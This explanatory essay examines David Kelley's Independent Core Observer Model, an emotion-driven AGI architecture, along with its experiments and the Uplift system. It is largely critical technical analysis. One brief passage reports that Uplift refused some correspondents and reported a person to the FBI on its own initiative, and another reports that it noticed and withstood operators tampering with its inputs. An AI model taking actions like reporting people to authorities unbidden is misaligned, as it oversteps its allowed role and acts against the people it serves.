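# David J. Kelley's Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM): an AI architecture driven by emotion

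## Why did Kelley put emotion at the centre of an AI design?

The Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM) is a design for artificial general intelligence in which numbers representing emotions determine what the system thinks about and does. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can handle more or less any intellectual task a person can. ICOM is a cognitive architecture, which is a blueprint for how the parts of a mind, such as memory, perception and choice, work together in software. David J. Kelley, a software designer, has published on ICOM since 2016, at first mostly with the AI researcher Mark Waser.

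Most AGI research studies intelligence as the ability to find the steps to a given goal. Kelley and Waser began with motivation, meaning why a system would act at all and why it would pursue one goal over another. A chess program has a good deal of intelligence but no motivation, because someone has to start it and a programmer has already written the goal of winning into its code. Kelley thinks that motivation in people comes from emotion, and that a machine with a humanlike mind needs something that serves the same function.

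### The people and the papers

Kelley came to AI from interface design. According to *David J. Kelley*, a profile page from the futurist non-profit Lifeboat Foundation, Kelley had spent over 18 years on human-machine interfaces and cared less about the technology than about "the emotional connection with users". Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, came from machine ethics. One critical early design decision, according to Waser's *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, is whether a machine should have moral emotions that it cannot rewrite. This idea is part of the case for ICOM's safety.

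Kelley described the design in chapters of *Google It*, a 2016 Springer book edited by Newton Lee. The same year, he and Waser presented it at BICA, an annual conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures whose papers appear in *Procedia Computer Science*. Kelley argued the case for emotion directly in *Critical Nature of Emotions in Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Kelley and Waser reported on experiments in *Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System* (2017), presented at the 2017 BICA meeting in Moscow. They followed this with a 2018 study of the feasibility of using ICOM systems for "behavioral modification in recalcitrant populations", which Kelley announced on the Lifeboat Foundation site.

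Two later papers changed the emphasis. *Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model Artificial General Intelligence Cognitive Architecture* (Kelley and Twyman, 2020) covers shaping the system's behaviour through its starting emotional values, its needs and its early experience. *Applying Independent Core Observer Model Cognitive Architecture to a Collective Intelligence System* (Kelley, 2020) describes a version in which people help build the machine's thoughts. Kelley is an author of every ICOM paper on this list.

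### A layer that assigns value

Kelley designed ICOM as a control system that sits on top of a more ordinary cognitive architecture. Other software sees, parses sentences and solves equations, and ICOM assigns a value to the results. Suppose a vision program identifies a dog. The identification alone doesn't determine whether the system should approach the dog, run from it or ignore it. In ICOM, the idea of the dog carries a set of emotional valences, each a number giving the strength of one emotion, and these numbers push the system towards one response or another. ICOM assigns values to possible actions in the same way.

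This division of labour makes sense only if the understanding part is close to finished. Kelley thought it was in 2016, when he wrote that the field had "effectively solved the problem" of generating context from data, citing a blog post on computer vision. That was premature, because image classifiers were good by then but software still handled ordinary language badly. The claim is much easier to defend in 2026, though the systems that made it so were developed without a value layer like ICOM's.

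Of the architectures Kelley names, MicroPsi is the closest to ICOM. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed it from a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. A MicroPsi agent has needs, such as energy, company and competence. When one of these runs low, an urge grows, and the urges compete to set the agent's goal. Emotions in MicroPsi are largely patterns in the agent's settings. Its arousal, attention and depth of planning shift with the state of its needs, and a particular combination of shifts amounts to something like fear or anger.

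Kelley writes that ICOM builds on "some key concepts" in MicroPsi, without listing them. In both designs, the reasons for acting come from inside the agent and have to do with needs. Kelley found that MicroPsi lacked "the internal emotional subjective experience along with retrospective behavior". Anyone with the code could check for retrospective behaviour, in which a system that stores emotional values with its ideas goes back to an old idea and evaluates it again. Subjective experience, the more ambitious half of the criticism, is much harder to check because nobody can yet measure it in either system. Kelley concedes that ICOM research will have to measure consciousness in a more controlled way, and that the measure under consideration, proposed by H. Porter of Portland State University, is itself too subjective.

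### The patients who could not decide

Kelley uses cases of brain injury to argue for emotion over a simpler way of assigning value. One is a 19th-century man who survived a steel bar through the head with most of his intelligence intact but, in Kelley's telling, lost the ability to feel and with it the ability to decide. The man is recognisably Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont whose tamping iron went through his skull in an explosion in 1848.

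The other case comes from *Descartes' Error*, a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. A patient with similar damage drove to the hospital on icy roads. Afterwards he calmly described how he had applied the rules for driving on ice while others panicked, braked and skidded. When he then had to choose between two dates for his next appointment, he listed the advantages and disadvantages of each for half an hour, until someone told him which day to come. He thanked them and left.

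Kelley argues that people who lose emotion cannot decide, so human choice needs emotion, and a machine that chooses needs it too if it is one "we want to behave like the human mind". That condition limits the conclusion to machines that imitate people, although the title of Kelley's article implies a claim about AGI in general.

Gage's case gives the argument very little support. John Harlow, the doctor who treated him, described him after the accident as fitful, profane, impatient with anyone who opposed his wishes, and prone to making plans and then dropping them. This describes a man who had trouble with decisions but still had emotions. The historian of psychology Malcolm Macmillan examined the records in *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000) and found little first-hand evidence about Gage's character and much that later writers had added. Gage also spent several years driving stagecoaches in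 Chile, which is hard to reconcile with an inability to make decisions.

Damasio's patient is a better case, but he drove on ice that morning and made the string of decisions it required quickly and well. He failed at choosing between two dates that hardly differed, where he had no rule for when to stop comparing. He may have lacked the feeling that makes one option seem better, or he may have lacked a way to break a tie, which a programmer can supply with a line of code that picks at random when two options score about the same. A missing tie-break does not explain the choices of another of Damasio's patients, Elliot, because those were not between near-equal options. Elliot kept a normal IQ after surgery for a brain tumour but went on to lose his job, his savings and his marriage.

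Damasio explained such patients with the somatic marker hypothesis. On this theory, past outcomes leave bodily feelings that mark an option as good or bad before a person has finished reasoning about it. The main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually come to prefer the other two decks, and their palms begin to sweat before they reach for a bad one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, keep drawing from the bad decks and show no such sweating. Bechara and colleagues also reported that healthy players started choosing well before they could explain why, which would suggest that feelings guided their choices before reasoning did.

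Later researchers found other explanations. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004 and found that those who chose well usually did know which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start. The patients then did about as well as healthy players, which suggests that they had trouble unlearning a first impression. Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the field in 2006 and thought the theory was worth pursuing but lacked good evidence that the bodily signals cause the choices. Emotion still very plausibly shapes human decisions, but the gambling studies do not establish the much stronger claim that people cannot decide without it.

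Kelley's sourcing here is thin. He cites an online column by a negotiation coach for Damasio's wider research, and a popular book by the physicist Michio Kaku for the central premise that emotions assign value in the human mind.

### From patients to machines

Even if human choice did depend on emotion, it would not follow that all choice does. Software agents built on language models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They select tools, abandon approaches that fail and choose between designs without a separate emotion module. Developers reward some outputs over others during training, and this gives the model preferences, stored in its weights, that rank its options. Kelley's argument holds only in a weaker form, that anything that chooses must have some way of ranking its options. People may do this through emotion, but training on rewards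 is evidently another way to produce a ranking.

Kelley could reasonably reply that somebody gave those agents their task. ICOM was always a proposal about having aims of one's own, which is different from carrying out an assignment, however long. Liu (2014) makes the same distinction between traditional planning agents, which act on goals that a user specifies, and self-motivated agents, which plan ahead in order to thrive in their worlds. Kyambadde goes further in a thesis on AGI, arguing that current work largely ignores qualitative states, such as felt pain or pleasure, and that these make self-direction possible in natural minds. If so, success on assigned tasks would not count against Kelley's proposal.

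However, a machine can direct itself with much less than a set of emotions. Merrick (2010) gave a Lego Mindstorms robot four value systems in turn, including ones that favoured novelty, interest and growing competence, and combined each with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The robot explored differently depending on its value system, and it didn't need joy or disgust to do so. *Cognitive motivations and foundations for building intelligent decision making systems* argues more generally that the role of motivators in acting and deciding is central, rather than emotional acting.

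Kelley might answer that interest is an emotion, and Kelley does classify interests that way. But then Merrick's robot has emotions too, and so perhaps does any program with a curiosity bonus. The claim that self-motivation needs emotion is then hard to dispute, but only because it is almost a definition. It supports building ICOM in particular only if it means that a machine needs something like the human set of emotions, and neither the evidence from the patients nor the reply about self-chosen aims shows that.

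### Eight emotions or seventy-two

To choose a set of emotions, Kelley wanted a model that describes how emotions relate to one another logically, with no commitment to how a brain produces them. Kelley therefore rejected the models of empirical psychologists, which rely on methods such as analysis of variance and factor analysis, as too focused on biology, and looked to clinical psychology instead. This seems to be a mistake, because these statistical methods work on questionnaire answers as well as on brain data. Factor analysis is a standard way to find out how many separate dimensions a set of emotion ratings contains, which would help someone choose between emotion models.

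The team began with the feelings wheel of Gloria Willcox, a therapist's chart that helps people put a name to what they feel. ICOM's version had 72 entries, each needing its own number. Kelley found it too cumbersome and moved to the psychologist Robert Plutchik's model, which has eight primary emotions in four pairs of opposites:

- joy and sadness
- trust and disgust
- fear and anger
- surprise and anticipation

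Each emotion varies in intensity, so serenity, joy and ecstasy are three strengths of one emotion. Emotions also combine, as joy and trust do to form love. This appealed to Kelley because combinations of eight numbers can cover much of what the wheel lists separately, using far less computation.

Plutchik's diagram places the most intense feelings at the centre. Kelley reversed it, so that each emotion starts at zero and grows outwards without a ceiling. An emotional state in ICOM is a list of eight decimal numbers. A state with joy at 0.8, trust at 0.6 and the rest at zero would be something like affection. Plutchik treats joy and sadness as opposites, but in ICOM they are separate entries, so both can be high at once unless another rule prevents it.

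Kelley finds it ironic that Plutchik thought emotions could not be modelled mathematically. But elsewhere Kelley attributes that opinion to George Norwood, whose web page on Plutchik is the article's reference for the model.

A programmer who wanted a ready-made theory of emotion might well have chosen the OCC model, published in 1988 by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. It has 22 types of emotion and something close to a rule for each. A person appraises events against goals, other people's actions against standards, and objects against tastes. Joy is the response to a desirable event, fear to the prospect of an undesirable one, and reproach to a blameworthy act. Kelley compares only Willcox and Plutchik by name in the 2016 article, but ICOM's design suggests why OCC would fit badly. An OCC agent must have goals before it can have most of its emotions, whereas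 in ICOM goals are supposed to come from emotions. Plutchik's model doesn't presuppose goals, but it also lacks OCC's rules for when each emotion arises, so Kelley had to supply them.

Plutchik held that the eight emotions are biologically primitive and evolved because they helped animals survive, as fear does when it makes an animal flee. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), argues instead that people learn their emotions. In her account, the brain starts with a coarse bodily feeling, which is pleasant or unpleasant and agitated or calm, and makes it into fear or anger using concepts learned from family, language and culture.

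Barrett claims that people learn fear itself, as well as what to be afraid of, whereas ICOM can be described as learning only the second, with fear built in. If Barrett is right, ICOM begins with eight emotions that humans acquire through their upbringing. A more faithful design would begin with perhaps two numbers, for pleasantness and arousal, and let the system form its own categories. Kelley could answer that the eight numbers are a convenient notation and that ICOM never depended on Plutchik's biology. That would be consistent with how Kelley chose the model, but it would also mean that using Plutchik's list gives no reason to expect human-like motivation from the machine, which was the point of including emotion.

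## How does ICOM turn an input into a feeling and an action?

Kelley divides ICOM into a core and an observer. The core compares each idea with the system's own emotional state and updates both. The observer is the software around the core, which handles input, filters out unimportant thoughts and carries out actions. A part called the context engine prepares ideas with emotional values. The core works only with these ideas and never receives a picture or moves a motor.

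### What the memory contains

Early versions of ICOM store their memory in three database tables. The first, a time log, records what has passed through the system and in what order. The second has a row for each context item, which can be an object, person, event or abstract idea, and each row includes eight emotional values. The third lists the links between items. An item and the items it links to form a context tree, and Kelley uses these trees to represent nearly everything in ICOM.

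The items have names only for the programmers' benefit. In Kelley's account, an item gets its meaning from its links and emotional values, so renaming "dog" to "item 4071" wouldn't change ICOM's behavior. Kelley admits that this runs into the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a program come to refer to anything outside it. Links and emotional values can't solve the problem by themselves, because a link leads only to another item and the values attached to a dog might fit a wolf equally well. The connection to real dogs has to come from the vision software, which Kelley leaves to others.

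The memory is not empty when the system starts. In 2016 Kelley listed thirteen predefined items, each with its own emotional values:

- Pain has the most negative values and pleasure the most positive.
- Paradox marks two things that ought to agree but don't. Its values are negative, so that the system dislikes contradictions and tries to resolve them.
- Pattern gives the system a liking for regularities, which Kelley copied from people.
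- Input marks what came from outside, so that the system can tell a perception from something it imagined.

The others are action, change, fear, need, new, recognition, similar and want. Fear is therefore both an item in memory and one of the eight numbers attached to every item, much as a person can think about fear without being afraid. Kelley had to guess the starting values, which matter a lot because new items get their values from older ones. A designer who wanted to instil ethics would presumably start with these values.

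Later versions use a graph database, which stores items as nodes, along with the connections between them. *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers* (Atreides, 2023) describes the database in Uplift, a seventh-generation ICOM system built at AGI Laboratory. Every node has emotional values, and so does every "surface" of a node, which seems to mean each place where the node connects to another. Ice cream can have one set of values as a dessert and another as a dairy product. Many nodes had ten or more surfaces, and some had over 1,500.

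The Uplift team began with less than a gigabyte of material, nearly all of it text, to which they had assigned emotional values. The system then generated values for new material itself. Its memory grew to more than 1.6 terabytes in under 1,000 cycles, but it could load at most 64 gigabytes at a time. By the end it could consider no more than about 4% of its memory at once, so its choice of what to load mattered a great deal. According to Atreides, the emotional values guided that choice.

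### The path of one input

Suppose a robot's camera shows a dog running towards it. The vision software identifies the dog, and the context engine looks for related items in memory, such as other dogs, barking and play. The engine then builds a context tree with this dog at the root and gives the dog emotional values derived from the related items.

The observer then filters out trees that the core doesn't need to process, such as those for a lamp post and some grass that the camera also picked up. Some inputs also trigger an automatic response from the observer, as touching a hot stove does in a person. Kelley mentions this kind of response for pain.

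If the dog gets through the filter, the core compares the values assigned to the dog with the system's emotional state and changes both. ICOM then searches for an action to go with the result. The core chooses only a general action, such as backing away, and other software works out how to turn the wheels. Kelley thinks this supporting software is the most complex part of the system and the core is fairly simple by comparison.

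To train ICOM for a particular job, a programmer limits its actions to those relevant to the job. The system tries combinations of these actions and comes to favour the ones that brought it pleasure. Kelley compares this to an evolutionary algorithm, which generates variants and keeps the best. It also resembles ordinary reinforcement learning with pleasure as the reward, so ICOM's way of choosing actions is closer to that of other AI than its terminology suggests.

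Atreides would object to the comparison. He calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers, a "weak and shallow imitation" of what the Uplift team did. A full set of emotional values does hold more information than a single rating, but a system that must either approach the dog or back away has to use those values to rank the two actions. If approaching would bring more joy and backing away would bring less fear, some rule has to determine how much joy is worth how much fear, and the extra information affects behaviour only through that rule.

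Uplift's actions included writing emails. The system selected nodes from its graph and passed their contents to a language model, which made several attempts at a draft. The system graded each draft on how well it matched the intended meaning and revised the material if none was good enough. Atreides describes the language model as a translator for thoughts already in the graph. This description is accurate only to the extent that the grading works, because a language model can easily add a reason or a fact that the graph didn't contain.

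Finally, ICOM stores the dog in memory with its new values. A process called the context pump finds stored items that are still interesting and puts them back in the core's queue, so ICOM can think without new input. Kelley's account of self-motivation depends heavily on the pump, because it always gives the core something to process and the core cannot stop itself.

### One cycle of the core

The system has two emotional states. Kelley calls the fast-changing one conscious and the slow-changing one subconscious. They work roughly like a reaction and a mood, and the names don't settle whether ICOM is conscious of anything. When a context tree arrives, the core goes through five steps:

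1. It applies the needs rules, which adjust the values according to what the system needs. A low battery might make a charger more attractive.
2. It applies the conscious rules, through which the new item changes the conscious state.
3. It applies the subconscious rules, which do the same to the subconscious state in much smaller amounts.
4. It adjusts the conscious state to reflect the subconscious one, as a bad mood can dampen good news.
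5. It adjusts the new item's own values to reflect both states.

Because of the last step, if the robot is in a bad mood when it meets a dog, its memory of the dog will keep some of that mood. Unrelated thoughts can also affect each other, since each one changes the state in which the next is processed. Atreides recognises this as a cognitive bias and considers it part of what makes the system humanlike. The order of events therefore matters too. For example, suppose fear starts at 0 and the conscious state moves halfway towards each new item. A fright of 8 raises fear to 4, and a calm item at 0 then lowers it to 2. The same two items in the opposite order leave fear at 4.

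The subconscious state is meant to keep the system stable, but a disturbance there would be the hardest to correct, because later experience changes that state so little. ICOM's emotional scale has no ceiling, so one value can grow until it overwhelms the others. Kelley writes that ICOM could in theory become "unstable or mentally ill" if important values drift too far. His team responded by adding limits, which in practice gave the scale a ceiling.

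Kelley's switch from Willcox's 72 emotions to Plutchik's eight reduced the computation in each cycle. The two states went from 144 values between them to 16, and Kelley counts one trigonometric calculation per value in each cycle, so the smaller model needs a ninth as many. The main benefit was probably that the rules became easier to write. If every emotion can influence every other, someone has to choose 5,184 numbers for a 72-emotion system but only 64 for an eight-emotion one. The saving in computation matters less because even 3.15 million cycles, the number in Kelley's large 2016 experiment, would need only about 450 million such calculations with the bigger model, which an ordinary computer can do in under a minute.

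Kelley uses trigonometry because he places the emotions around a circle and averages them as directions. Plutchik's opposites lie on opposite sides of the circle, so they cancel out. A state with joy at 6 and sadness at 6 gets the same average as a state with neither. Any rule that relies on the average will therefore miss mixed feelings.

### An example with numbers

Kelley describes how a new item gets its values from the items around it, but the rules for the steps after that are unpublished. All the numbers below and the rules for changing the two states are therefore illustrative. The example leaves out the needs rules and five of the eight emotions. It measures interest by anticipation, since Plutchik treats interest as mild anticipation.

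The dog is new, so it has no values of its own. It links to five items that do, and it takes their average.

| Item | Joy | Fear | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs in general | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Barking | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Play | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Pain | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| New | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| This dog (average) | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the conscious state moves halfway towards the dog's values, and the subconscious state moves a hundredth of the way towards them. The conscious state then moves a tenth of the way towards the subconscious state. Finally, the dog's values move a tenth of the way towards the average of the two states.

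| | Joy | Fear | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious state at the start | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Subconscious state at the start | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conscious state after meeting the dog | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Subconscious state after meeting the dog | 3.01 | 1.03 | 2.04 |
| Conscious state after the subconscious effect | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| This dog after the cycle | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

The robot is now more alert and slightly more afraid, but its underlying mood has barely changed. If the threshold for interest is 5, the dog's 5.7 exceeds it, so the context pump returns the dog to the queue.

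On the second pass the dog has values of its own, so the average covers six items and again comes out at about 4, 4 and 6. The robot's calm mood had made the dog slightly less frightening, but the average removes almost all of that effect because the dog's own history counts for only a sixth of the result. ICOM would learn to like this dog mainly by adding links to good experiences with it, or by coming to like dogs in general.

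The robot would also keep thinking about the dog until new associations lowered the average or a separate rule made it lose interest. Even if the system stopped treating the dog as new and dropped that link, the dog's anticipation value would be about 5.5, which is still over the threshold. A working version needs something like boredom, which the averaging rule doesn't provide.

### Measuring "qualia"

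Kelley also uses these numbers to define subjective experience. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia, such as the hurt of a burn or the look of red. In ICOM, the qualia of a thought are the difference between the system's emotional state before the thought and its emotional state afterwards:

qualia = emotional state after − emotional state before

In the example, the conscious state's joy increases by about 1.0, its fear by about 1.4 and its anticipation by about 1.3. Kelley considers these values an objective measurement of experience because anyone with access to the program can read them.

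Subtracting the old values from the new objectively measures a change in some variables. A weather station also stores numbers and updates them when conditions change, and one could subtract its old readings from the new ones without learning whether it feels cold. Unlike a weather station, ICOM uses its numbers to evaluate things and choose actions, but the subtraction doesn't detect that difference.

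The measure also gives odd results if one takes it as a measure of feeling. A person with a constant ache is always in pain, but an ICOM system whose pain-related values stayed high and steady would have zero qualia. If a programmer multiplied every value and threshold by ten and adjusted the rules to match, the system would behave exactly as before, but its qualia would be ten times as large.

Kelley's defence relies on the computational theory of mind, which holds that mental states are computations. If human feelings are computations in the brain, then once we have described ICOM's computations, there is nothing more to find in it. On this view, the experience is subjective only from the core's point of view, and an outsider can read it directly.

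If the theory is true, a machine running the right computation has experiences. Kelley would still need to show that ICOM runs the right computation, which means showing that updating two lists of eight numbers resembles what the brain does when a person feels afraid, in the ways that matter for feeling. Many philosophers accept the theory for reasoning and planning but doubt that it explains experience.

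Kelley's wider theory of consciousness also draws on global workspace theory, which offers more promising support. In that theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. We can inspect a program for such a workspace, and Atreides uses the term for the material that Uplift loads into memory in each cycle. But the theory mainly explains which information a mind can report and act on, and philosophers dispute whether that also explains why conscious thought feels like anything.

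Kelley has not been consistent about where ICOM's consciousness comes from. In a 2016 book chapter, self-awareness emerges as the system processes context in more complex ways. In the article on emotions from the same year, Kelley writes that consciousness in ICOM is "by design" and that it is "really incorrect" to call it emergent, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on how little that word explains. But a few paragraphs earlier in the same article, Kelley calls the conscious mind an "emergent" effect. Kelley acknowledges that the team uses the word loosely.

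The two accounts imply different things about a very small ICOM with, say, twenty items in memory. If consciousness emerges with complexity, this system probably lacks it. If the core produces awareness by the way it processes data, the system should have some from its first cycle. The qualia measure can't show which account is right, since it would give a number in either case.

### What a programmer would still need

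A competent programmer could build something like ICOM from the published descriptions, but could not rebuild Kelley's system, mainly because he has not published the rule matrices. These are the tables of numbers that determine how each emotion affects the others and how the two states respond to an item. The code is also unpublished. Much of ICOM's behaviour depends on the matrices. The example above uses made-up fractions in their place, and different fractions would produce a robot that panics or one that hardly reacts.

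Terms also change meaning between papers. The observer is sometimes a filter in front of the core and sometimes the whole surrounding system, including its reflexes. The model's name suggests that the core itself observes. A programmer therefore can't tell whether a pain reflex bypasses the core or only follows from its output. In the 2016 experiments, a cycle was one context tree passing through the core, while an Uplift cycle could involve up to 64 gigabytes of material and many thoughts at once, so cycle counts from the two systems aren't comparable.

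The number of emotions is also unclear. Kelley and Waser adopt Plutchik's eight in their 2017 paper but print notation for 72, apparently left over from the Willcox version. Kelley also says the eight-emotion system's subjective experience is "twice as complex" as its predecessor's, which seems backwards if the predecessor had 72 emotions. The likely explanation is that the earlier system never used all 72, since the data Kelley published from one of its experiments cover only four.

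## What did the experiments on ICOM find?

The early experiments on ICOM tracked how the system's emotional values changed when its input changed. Two sets of these experiments, Series 3 and 4, were isolation studies, in which Kelley's team cut off the system's input for a while and then restored it. In 2019 the team gave an intelligence test to a version of ICOM that works with people, and compared its results with those of humans.

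### Pain after isolation

In series 3, the team stopped the input and then restarted it as pain. The conscious values turned negative, as one would expect, but the subconscious values, which represent the system's underlying mood, rose.

Kelley and Waser concluded in their 2017 paper that ICOM prefers any input, even pain, to no input at all. The preference looked illogical to them at first, but they came to think it makes sense for anything that has to survive in the real world. They took this unexpected but humanlike response as a very good sign that they were capturing the essence of human motivation.

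People sometimes choose pain over having nothing to do. In *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues left volunteers alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. The volunteers had all said earlier that they would pay to avoid the shock, yet 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

Those volunteers had a choice, whereas in series 3 the researchers switched the pain on, so a rise in some of the system's values isn't a preference in the same sense. ICOM can choose between actions, so the team could have offered it an action that ended the isolation but caused pain, and counted how often ICOM chose it.

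A much simpler explanation is that the rise follows from the rules the team wrote. For example, a made-up system might have just two numbers, a reaction and a mood. The reaction moves halfway towards the value of each input, and pain has a value of −8. The mood drops by 0.1 in every cycle without input and rises by 0.2 in every cycle with input of any kind.

| | Reaction | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
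| After ten cycles without input | 0 | −1.0 |
| After one cycle of pain | −4 | −0.8 |
| After five cycles of pain | −7.75 | 0 |

This toy system produces the same pattern as series 3, though it is clearly not a model of human motivation. ICOM's unpublished rules are more complicated, but some of them concern the system's needs. If one of those needs is input, any input will satisfy it, including pain.

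Kelley and Waser could fairly reply that human preferences also come from rules of some kind, which evolution produced. But it still matters whether the designers put this particular preference in. If they did, series 3 mainly confirms that the software does what they programmed it to do. The result would be more interesting if the preference came from an interaction between rules that they wrote for other reasons.

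The team also reproduced series 3 on paper. This is a useful check for bugs, but it adds no further evidence about human motivation, because the same rules and starting values give the same results on paper as in software. If anything, it supports the simpler explanation.

The researchers' surprise is also weak evidence of motivation, because programs with no motivation can easily surprise the people who wrote them. Atreides describes a grid in which simple rules determine each layer from the one before, yet people still can't predict the resulting patterns.

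### Forty experiments

Series 4 was much larger, with 3.15 million cycles in 40 experiments:

- 20 control experiments
- 10 with random input and isolation
- 10 with sensory input and isolation

Using two kinds of input was a good idea because it could help show what the system responds to. If random input relieves isolation as well as sensory input does, the system is responding to the arrival of input rather than its meaning. That would fit the claim that any input is better than none, but it would make the system less like a person, who would presumably prefer a voice to static.

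The number of cycles makes the study look stronger than it is. Each cycle starts from the emotional state the previous one left, so the 3.15 million cycles are not independent observations. The study has at most 40 independent runs, averaging about 79,000 cycles each. It may have fewer, because if the program has no randomness, 20 control runs with identical input would give identical results and count as only one observation.

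Kelley and Waser also don't give effect sizes, which readers would need to compare a rise in the subconscious values with the ordinary variation in the control runs. They have no baseline from another architecture, or from a copy of ICOM with the needs rules switched off, which would test the simpler explanation directly. Nobody outside the team has replicated the isolation studies, which would be hard to do without the code.

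The isolation studies therefore show that ICOM's values can change in a pattern that resembles a human response, though the causes of that pattern may differ from those in humans.

### The 2019 test against humans

The next version of ICOM was the mediated artificial superintelligence, or mASI, in which people called mediators help build the system's thoughts. Mediators see the material the system is working on and add related ideas and emotional values to it before the core processes it. They do much of what the context engine does in the original design, drawing on a lifetime of human knowledge.

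Kelley reported the first results in *Preliminary Results and Analysis of an Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM) Cognitive Architecture in a Mediated Artificial Super Intelligence (mASI) System* (2019). The study compared the mASI with more than 30 individuals and with a team of mostly teenage boys. All took a matrix reasoning test, in which each problem shows a pattern of shapes with one missing and the test-taker works out what belongs in the gap. The maximum score was 23.

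The project's supporters drew broad conclusions from this comparison. Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* reproduces a business use case for the system that cites Kelley's preliminary studies. According to the use case, average people using a system like the mASI outpaced a group of highly intelligent people who had trained together. Results from one kind of puzzle can't support its further claim that such systems "outperform human intellect across the board".

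Even a perfect score wouldn't tell us how much ICOM contributed, because groups can do better than their members with hardly any software. If five people each had a 70% chance of solving each problem and made their mistakes independently, each would score about 16 out of 23 on average, while a majority vote would score about 19, or 84%. With eleven people, the vote would score about 21. Real people tend to find the same problems hard, so the actual gain would be smaller, but a simple vote is still the obvious baseline for the mASI.

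The 2019 study compared only one team and one mASI, with different people working under different conditions, so the result could easily reflect who happened to be in each. A fair test would have given the same mediators the same problems twice, once with ICOM and once with a plain voting tool. The team was also mostly teenage boys, an odd sample to represent human groups in general.

The study used three other tests, which were meant to look for signs of a humanlike or conscious mind:

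- In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.
- The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's test uses optical illusions. If a machine that has never met an illusion before reports the same effect that people do, Yampolskiy takes this as evidence that it had a similar experience.
- Porter's method rates a system on a series of features associated with consciousness. Kelley had already described this measure as too subjective.

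The mediators undermine all three tests. A judge in the Turing test would partly be talking to people. The problem is worse in the illusion test, because the mediators see illusions as everyone else does, so a humanlike answer could come from them rather than the software. Porter's ratings would at best apply to the combination of people and software.

Kelley's claims were more cautious than those in the use case. The paper calls the results preliminary and the study "not conclusive", and presents them as a justification for further research. That caution seems about right for a study of this kind. The study most needed a follow-up test without the mediators.

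### What Uplift did

Uplift, the seventh-generation ICOM system, was also an mASI, and AGI Laboratory ran it from mid-2019 to January 2022. According to Atreides, Uplift refused to correspond with several trolls and reported one person to the FBI.

Uplift's memory grew to 1.6 terabytes, adding at least 1.6 gigabytes per cycle on average, which is more than its entire starting memory. Atreides emphasizes this growth, but size is a poor measure of intelligence, since a program that downloads web pages can fill a disk much faster. Atreides says the system also went through phases of inspecting and refining its memory. To show that this made it more capable, the team could have asked it the same questions at 10 gigabytes and at a terabyte and had outsiders grade the answers.

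He also reports abilities that the team had not designed, including running simulations and some emotional control. In The Entropy Podcast's *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, Atreides describes trying to make Uplift reverse its conclusions by tampering with the metadata and emotions that groups of people fed into it. The conclusions didn't change, but a stray thought appeared that read "I see what you did there".

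The conclusions held, which is some evidence that the mediators' emotional input did not simply dictate them. But this is also slightly awkward for ICOM, because emotional values are supposed to drive the system's decisions. If changing those values made no difference, something else must have kept the conclusions the same, perhaps the values already stored in memory. One informal trial is not enough to identify the cause.

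In the same interview, Atreides says that Uplift's starting material included a lot of writing by his co-founder, Kelley. The system picked up many of Kelley's quirks, and the team joked that he had made a "weak and slightly quirkier clone of himself". Kelley's prose, rather than the emotional core, may therefore be the main reason Uplift wrote like a person with opinions and a sense of humor.

The project's last milestone was a policy report. The team told Uplift it would be advising a small country, and let it research the country and the relevant subjects from scratch. Uplift produced 13 pages of advice covering about half a dozen policy areas. The report contained steps to take, cited sources, recommended partnerships, a description of competing interests and suggestions for what data to collect next. Atreides says the team monitored the research closely but did not intervene.

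If that is correct, it was impressive for the time. In January 2022, public language models could write fluent paragraphs but were bad at keeping a long document coherent and often invented their sources. How impressive depends on how good the advice was and how much of it came from people, including any mediators outside the core team. An independent panel could have judged the advice, and full logs could have shown how much people contributed. AGI Laboratory offers a technical summary and supplementary material on several milestones to people who ask through a contact form.

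In November 2023 Atreides wrote that Uplift was still "the most advanced AI system by a very wide margin", as measured from this milestone. The evidence doesn't support this. His team chose the milestone, and a single report can't establish a lead over systems that nobody gave the same task. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, which could draft policy advice on almost any country in a few minutes. A reasonable comparison would have given both systems the same brief and had policy experts grade the results without knowing which was which. Today, AI systems that search the web routinely write long reports with sources.

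### "Made out of people"

In May 2021, Mind Matters asked Eric Holloway, a regular critic of claims about AI, what he thought of Uplift. He found it very hard to work out what the system was, and called it a case of "Soylent AI" because, like the food in the 1973 film *Soylent Green*, it is "really made out of people". If someone reviews the prompts, they can steer the system to the right part of its knowledge graph and perhaps adjust the answer too, so it should be more coherent than a fully automatic system.

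Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which promotes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism." The center is part of the Discovery Institute, best known for advocating intelligent design. The outlet's editors would probably be skeptical of any machine that seemed to think like a person. Holloway was also commenting on promotional material and blog posts, and his point about human reviewers was conditional.

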